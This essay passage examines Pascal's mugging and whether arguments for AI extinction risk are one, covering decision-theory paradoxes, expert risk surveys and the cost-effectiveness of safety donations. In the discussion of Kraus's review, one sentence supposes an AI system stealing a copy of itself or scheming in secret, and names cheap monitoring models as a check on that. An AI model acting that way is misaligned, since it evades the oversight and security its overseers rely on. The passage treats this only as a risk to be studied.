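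Another reply is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Monton defends this policy in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), arguing that people who maximise expected utility will sometimes face a high probability of ending up needlessly poor and close to death. He calls it "Nicolausian discounting" after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714. If Pascal treated probabilities below one in a billion as zero, he could ignore the mugger whatever the mugger promised.

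But almost any outcome becomes improbable if we describe it in enough detail. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a 50% chance of ten more happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, and a person who ignored every one of them would see no value in the offer. Cibinel, in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023), argues that anyone who ignores small probabilities therefore needs a procedure for deciding which ones to ignore, and that one kind of procedure brings back the absurd verdicts.

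Beckstead and Thomas repair the policy by ignoring only the very best and very worst possible outcomes, except to break ties. This avoids the trouble with detailed descriptions, but the threshold still produces strange results. A chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives that fell just below the threshold would be no better than a chance of creating one that fell just above it. And a gamble just above the threshold could still be worth giving up any certain good for, if the prize were large enough.

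The remaining reply is that the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer if the chance that he is telling the truth falls at least in proportion to the size of the offer, because the expected value then stops growing. This extends Pascal's point about the 20,000 livres to promises of every size. Robin Hanson similarly suggested in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that a random person's claim to control the fate of a great many people probably has little to do with what happens to them.

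The reply works well against muggers, but as a general rule it makes some truths nearly impossible to learn. Suppose someone starts with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ that a certain discovery would let them help 10³⁰ people, then finds evidence a trillion times more likely if this is true than if it is false. Evidence that strong would settle almost any ordinary question, but here it raises the probability only to about 10⁻¹⁸. Yudkowsky had a similar worry about penalising hypotheses that would take enormous computing power to simulate. By that standard, we should suspect that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop would take far less computing power.

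### The devil's 50,000 offers

Beckstead and Thomas prove that any rule for comparing gambles must have at least one of three unwelcome features, and they introduce the proof with a story. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. Next he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and reduces its probability by only 0.1%, so you accept them all. After 50,000 exchanges, your ticket promises 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but its chance of working is less than one in 10²¹, and you die that night.

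You can respond to the story in three ways:

- You can be **timid**, and at some point refuse to accept a slightly lower probability for any increase in the prize, however large.
- You can deny that "better than" is **transitive**. Each ticket is then better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.
- You can be **reckless**, and conclude that you chose well, because a tiny chance of a sufficiently large prize really is better than any certain good.

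Capping utility and discounting small probabilities are both forms of timidity. Doubting the offer doesn't help here, because the story stipulates the odds on each ticket.

Recklessness also has problems, which Beckstead and Thomas illustrate with the St Petersburg gamble. You toss a coin until it lands heads, and win 2 units of utility if this happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The expected value is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + …, or 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Every possible prize is finite, so whatever you win, you would rather trade it for another play of the gamble.

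Kosonen explains how someone could exploit this preference by giving a reckless person a slightly better version of the gamble, with one extra unit added to each prize. Once the person learns what they have won, they will pay $100 to swap it for a new St Petersburg gamble. If they foresee this, they will pay $50 beforehand to prevent the swap, and so spend $50 to keep something they already had.

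Recklessness also brings back Pascal's original wager. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of some finite prize is better than a certain good, the same chance of an infinite prize must be at least as attractive. Beckstead and Thomas show that, given a few modest assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any certain finite reward. Barrett, citing the philosopher Amanda Askell, adds in *In Defence of Moderation* that such a person can't rely on rival gods to cancel one another out, since it would be "suspiciously convenient" if the probabilities balanced exactly in every case.

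Kosonen's survey concludes that the debate remains unresolved. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), Schwitzgebel replies to Beckstead and Thomas that people managed without formal decision theory for most of history, and that we can put it aside without being irrational when it leads to paradox. This is a reasonable way to treat the mugger, whom hardly anyone thinks we should pay. It is less helpful for a chance of one in 10,000 or one in a million, where people disagree about whether the theory has broken down.

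### Galef and Askell on small risks

Galef discussed such cases with Askell in the Rationally Speaking episode *Amanda Askell on "Pascal's Wager and other low risks with high stakes"* (2017). Askell, who is not religious, argued that the wager is much harder to rebut than most people think. They then discussed other decisions involving unlikely events with high stakes, including whether to round such risks down to zero, whether it matters how measurable a risk is, and whether to allow for the chance of being scammed.

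Rounding down saves effort, but it can go wrong when a small risk recurs. Suppose a driver has one chance in five million of dying on each trip and ignores any risk below one in a million. The driver will never wear a seat belt, although over 50,000 trips the risk adds up to about one in 100. Anyone who rounds down must therefore decide how many occasions to count together.

A listener's blog post, *Pascal's Wager* (2017), mentions a comment in the episode about whether climate change fits the wager, and compares acting on climate change to buying home insurance. Insurance resembles the wager in that you accept a small certain loss to avoid a possible disaster, but it is not paradoxical. If a £300,000 house has one chance in 1,000 of burning down this year, the expected loss is £300, so a £200 premium is worth paying. The purchase makes sense without an astronomical number because the probability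 is modest and the loss is finite.

An insurer can also estimate the chance of a fire from past claims. Pascal had no record of magicians from the Seventh Dimension, so his "one in 10 quadrillion" was a guess. Had he guessed one in 10 quintillion, a thousandth of that, the expected gain would have dropped from 100 Utils to 0.1 and he should have refused. Nothing he knew favoured one figure over the other. This is a good reason to distrust a calculation that depends on such a guess, but not a reason to assume that the risk is zero, since the guess could be too low as well as too high.

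Another reason to distrust the mugger is that he may be running a scam. He can easily add zeros to his promise, and he will add as many as he needs. Anyone known to pay would soon meet more muggers, as one commenter on Yudkowsky's post feared. A homeowner estimating the risk of fire does not have this problem, because the number of past fires does not depend on how easily he is fooled.

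## Whether the argument for AI risk is a Pascal's mugging

### Why Chivers gives to malaria charities

Chivers accepts the arithmetic behind AI safety work. Bostrom and others have estimated how many people could ever live if humanity avoids extinction. The total is so large that slightly reducing even a small chance of extinction seems to matter more than anything else a person could do. "If you follow the maths through, it's legitimate," Chivers told an interviewer. But he said it always reminds him of Pascal's mugging, and he sometimes wonders whether working on AI safety means falling for one.

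Chivers still thinks it is good that some people work on AI risk. He donates to GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per pound, and he is happy for it to spend his money on malaria and deworming.

Chivers also has a reason for this choice that doesn't depend on the Pascal's mugging objection. He doubts that his money would make a difference to a large AI research institute, but he knows that a certain amount given to the Against Malaria Foundation will save a life. This reason would hold even if the chance of extinction were 50%, because it is about what an extra donation would achieve. In memos for a private summit in 2026, prominent AI safety researchers and leaders broadly agreed that they were short of talent, not funding. If they are right, a gifted researcher can add much more than a small donor can, and Chivers can consistently approve of the researchers while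 paying for malaria nets.

### The reply that the risk is too large to be a mugging

A commenter on the interview objected that Chivers was misusing the term "Pascal's mugging". The commenter wrote that Pascal's muggings involve probabilities below about one in a trillion and payoffs that may exceed the best future humanity could reach, and suggested that Chivers was worried about something more ordinary, such as an argument that needs many separate claims to be true.

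*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* makes the same reply. It describes asking people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct within ten years, and getting answers of 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. None said the chance was one in a sextillion but the stakes made up for it. Its own estimate, given only as a forced guess, is perhaps 1%. That is about the proportion of Americans in prison or jail, and people reason about chances of that size all the time.

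People who work in AI safety are likely to think the risk is high, or they would have chosen other jobs. But forecasters and researchers outside the field also give figures far above one in a trillion. A 2022 forecasting tournament asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, to estimate the risk. The two groups' estimates differed about tenfold and hardly converged even after the participants had read each other's reasons and worked in teams. A listener quoted the tournament's report on the website of The Studies Show, a podcast that Chivers hosts with the psychologist Stuart Ritchie.

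Katja Grace, who had asked Chivers which of his reasons for writing the book he meant, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The newest panel figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In May and June 2026, the institute asked experts to imagine two futures. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

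| Who answered | Outcome | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3.9% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
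| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 10% |
| Prominent people in AI safety, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |

The 2026 panel's figures are not estimates of extinction, a much more extreme outcome. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.13% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, more than five times their figure for extinction.

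Even so, the lowest number in the table is nearly four billion times as large as one in a trillion. Some individual sceptics give lower numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun at under 0.01% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. In the 2022 tournament, seven people answered exactly zero. Among the other participants, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%.

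Critics who call AI risk a Pascal's mugging should therefore say whether they think the probability is negligible or would ignore the risk even if it weren't. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* complains that philosophers who dismiss AI risk seldom make this clear. Critics who think the probability is negligible disagree about AI with most of the people in the table. If they accept 5% and would still ignore the risk, they need to explain why they don't ignore a 5% chance of dying in an operation.

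### How far to trust the estimates

All these figures are opinions, because there are no past cases of extinction by AI to count. Respondents read a description of the outcome and give the number that seems right to them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction while others include lesser disasters.

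Survey results depend heavily on who answers, and may also depend on the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted a question from Grace's 2023 survey. Before the event, the median answer fell between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers in Grace's survey. The paper suggests several explanations: people who attend an event about AI risk are not typical, the Harvard question had an extra phrase, respondents chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced for two more years. Even within Grace's survey, a journalist could honestly report either the median of 5% or the mean of 16.2%, which was higher because a minority gave very high answers.

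The 25% in the table has a similar problem. Commenters pointed out that the summit's organisers had chosen guests partly because they already shared certain views, and had given them memos by some of the best-known members of the group. So although the survey is good evidence of what that group believes, it gives a newcomer little reason to believe the same.

Some people suspect the motives of those who give high numbers. In 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Many people took this for a blunder or fear marketing, since the company was about to sell shares to the public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that influential figures had said much the same for years, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, whose estimate is 10% to 20%. A mugger names whatever number will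 get him the wallet at that moment, so an estimate that someone has repeated for years to any audience is less suspicious, though it could still be wrong.

A listener to The Studies Show questioned whether an expert who thinks the risk is small can tell one chance in 1,000 from one in 100,000. If not, a respondent who means "almost certainly not" may write 0.1% because it looks small. The surveys would then be least reliable at the low end, where a critic who suspects a Pascal's mugging would put the true figure. They show that many informed people think the risk is substantial, but they can't show that sceptics believe it is as high as their answers suggest.

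The 2026 panel's figures also depend on how fast AI progresses, which experts find hard to predict. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same panel, found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The vast majority of the forecasts predicted much slower progress than AI company leaders, who warn that superintelligence is imminent. If those leaders are closer to right about the speed of progress, the 10% in the table deserves more weight than the 2%.

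Galef and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord discussed how to estimate these probabilities, and which risks he considers overrated and underrated, in Rationally Speaking's *Humanity on the precipice* (2021). In his earlier book *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at about one in ten. *Why is Toby Ord's likelihood of human extinction due to AI* quotes his method. He takes the experts' overall view to be that there is about a one in two chance of AI outperforming humans at almost every task within the century, and starts from that figure. His one in ten then implies a one in five chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives.

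Ord warns against treating the numbers as objective or precise. He means them to show "the right order of magnitude", according to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*. He also argues that a sceptic who says one in 100 is closer to his own one in ten than it seems, because it takes little evidence to move between the two figures, and either would make the risk a global priority. The mathematics supports him. One in ten is odds of 1 to 9, and one in 100 is odds of 1 to 99, so evidence 11 times more likely if AI is safe than if it is dangerous would take someone from the first to the second. To get down to one in a trillion, the evidence would have to be about 100 billion times more likely if AI is safe. This assumes that one in ten was a reasonable starting point, which a determined sceptic denies.

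### The objection on The Studies Show

Chivers returned to the subject in *The AI apocalypse debate* (2023), an episode of The Studies Show. Ritchie played a sceptic and questioned Chivers on each argument. The show notes list Grace's survey, an article by the journalist Timothy B. Lee on why he isn't worried, and a *Nature* editorial that calls talk of AI doomsday a distraction.

One unconvinced listener thought the argument for AI risk resembled Pascal's wager, because there was no evidence that anything bad would happen and only the size of the imagined disaster made it seem worth acting on. He asked how it differed from the weakly supported claims about placebos, breastfeeding and psychedelics that the show had covered. He said people could also argue for promoting these just in case, since they might do good and probably do no harm, but he expected the hosts to scoff at that. Chivers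 does not appear to have answered him.

The listener is right that an outcome being frightening is not evidence that it will happen. But while researchers can sensibly wait for trial results before recommending a placebo, waiting for direct evidence about human extinction is dangerous because nobody can run a trial of it.

People assessing AI risk can also examine indirect evidence, whereas Bostrom's Pascal had nothing comparable to investigate. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's book and asks how hard it is to give a superintelligent AI goals that suit people, whether an AI with the wrong goals would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds one. Facts about the world can change the answers. For example, a system will find it harder to steal a copy of itself if AI companies tighten their security,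 and harder to scheme in secret if cheap models can reliably monitor more capable ones.

Kraus thinks Yudkowsky's near certainty of disaster is premature, but that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high.

Another listener proposed a test. Climate scientists predicted that gradual warming would bring gradually increasing harm, and it did. If superintelligent AI would be catastrophic, he argued, slightly less intelligent AI should already be doing serious damage, and in 2023 he knew of almost none. He expected the reply that the danger appears only after a sudden leap in ability, and complained that this can't be falsified. Kraus likewise finds that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear why they expect a sharp break between AI that is safe to study and AI that could kill everyone. The test is fair to anyone who expects the danger to grow gradually, but it can't reassure someone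 with good independent reasons to expect a leap.

### Whether the argument needs future generations

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* thinks the essay answers the wrong objection. In the commenter's view, the tiny probability that troubles critics is the probability that septillions of people will live in the future, not the probability of extinction. Multiplying that tiny probability by all those lives makes preventing extinction seem to outweigh every other concern.

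The commenter adds that a high risk of extinction makes this objection stronger, because humanity is then less likely to last long enough to produce so many people. If the risk were 10% in every future century, humanity would survive nine more centuries on average, and its chance of surviving 100 would be about one in 38,000. The expected future can be astronomically large only if the risk falls sharply after the present danger passes, which may happen but is another premise that needs defending.

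This counts against the calculation that Chivers called legitimate, because it began with Bostrom's future lives, but not against worrying about AI. The same commenter agrees that people should care a lot about a 10% chance of extinction, whatever they think of the distant future. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance that all of them die is 800 million expected deaths.

### What one donation changes

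A reader of the essay who works in AI safety suggested a better argument for the critics. Even if the total risk (the probability that the catastrophe happens) is far from tiny, one person may be able to change it by only a vanishingly small amount. The surveys don't address this argument because they cover only total risk.

The cost of saving a life through AI safety research depends heavily on how much of the risk the research removes. Suppose, as an invented example, that the total risk is 5% and a £1 million project would remove one millionth of it. The probability of catastrophe falls by 0.05 × 0.000001, or one in 20 million. With 8 billion people alive, the project saves 400 lives in expectation, at £2,500 each. If the project were a hundred times less effective, it would save four lives in expectation, at £250,000 each.

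Suppose also that a malaria charity can save a life for £4,000. The AI project is the better choice in the first case and more than 60 times worse in the second. The project and the charity are equally good if the project removes about 0.6 millionths of the risk, and nobody can measure an effect that small. The effect depends on whether the research succeeds, whether AI companies use it, and whether someone else would soon have done it anyway. The research could even increase the risk by helping a company build a more dangerous system sooner.

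Disagreement about the total risk matters less than disagreement about the marginal effect. If we replace the 5% with the superforecasters' 0.38% but keep the more hopeful marginal effect, saving a life costs about £33,000. With the AI experts' 3.9%, it costs about £3,200. That is a tenfold difference, while guesses about the marginal effect could easily differ by a hundredfold or more.

The guesses are also likely to be too high. The essay describes the "optimizer's curse", in which people who pick the option that looks best tend to pick one whose benefits they have overestimated. The more uncertain the estimates are, the larger the mistake can be. A donor choosing among speculative AI projects should therefore expect the chosen project to do less good than estimated. Estimates for malaria charities can be too high for the same reason, but there is much more evidence to correct them.

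These figures don't include future generations, so the case for the project can be strong without an astronomical payoff. It is harder to say whether the donor faces a tiny probability. The whole project reduces the probability of catastrophe by one in 20 million, which is 50,000 times greater than one in a trillion. But someone who gives £50 pays for only one 20,000th of the project, and so reduces the probability by one in 400 billion. If the project is a hundred times less effective, that falls to one in 40 trillion, which is small enough to meet the commenter's definition of a mugging. Yet the cost per life saved is the same whether someone gives £50 or £1 million. Any large project can look like a mugging if we divide it among enough people, just as a driver who considers each trip separately can dismiss the danger every time and never wear a seat belt.

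In other parts of life, people accept having only a tiny chance of making a difference. Suppose a voter has one chance in ten million of deciding an election, and the better candidate's victory would be worth £100 to each of 60 million people. The vote has an expected value to the country of £600, a good return on half an hour, although it will almost certainly change nothing. Similarly, suppose an aircraft inspector's check of one bolt lowers by one in a million the chance of a crash that would kill 200 people. The check saves 0.0002 lives in expectation, and few passengers would want the inspector to skip it.

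These comparisons show that a small chance of making a difference is no reason to do nothing, but not that AI safety projects are as worthwhile as inspecting aircraft. Airlines operate so many flights that inspections almost certainly save lives overall, and crash records help investigators learn which checks matter. Past elections give a rough idea of how close the next one will be. Someone who funds AI safety can find out whether a company adopted a new method of monitoring its systems, but if no catastrophe follows, they may never know whether the method prevented one.
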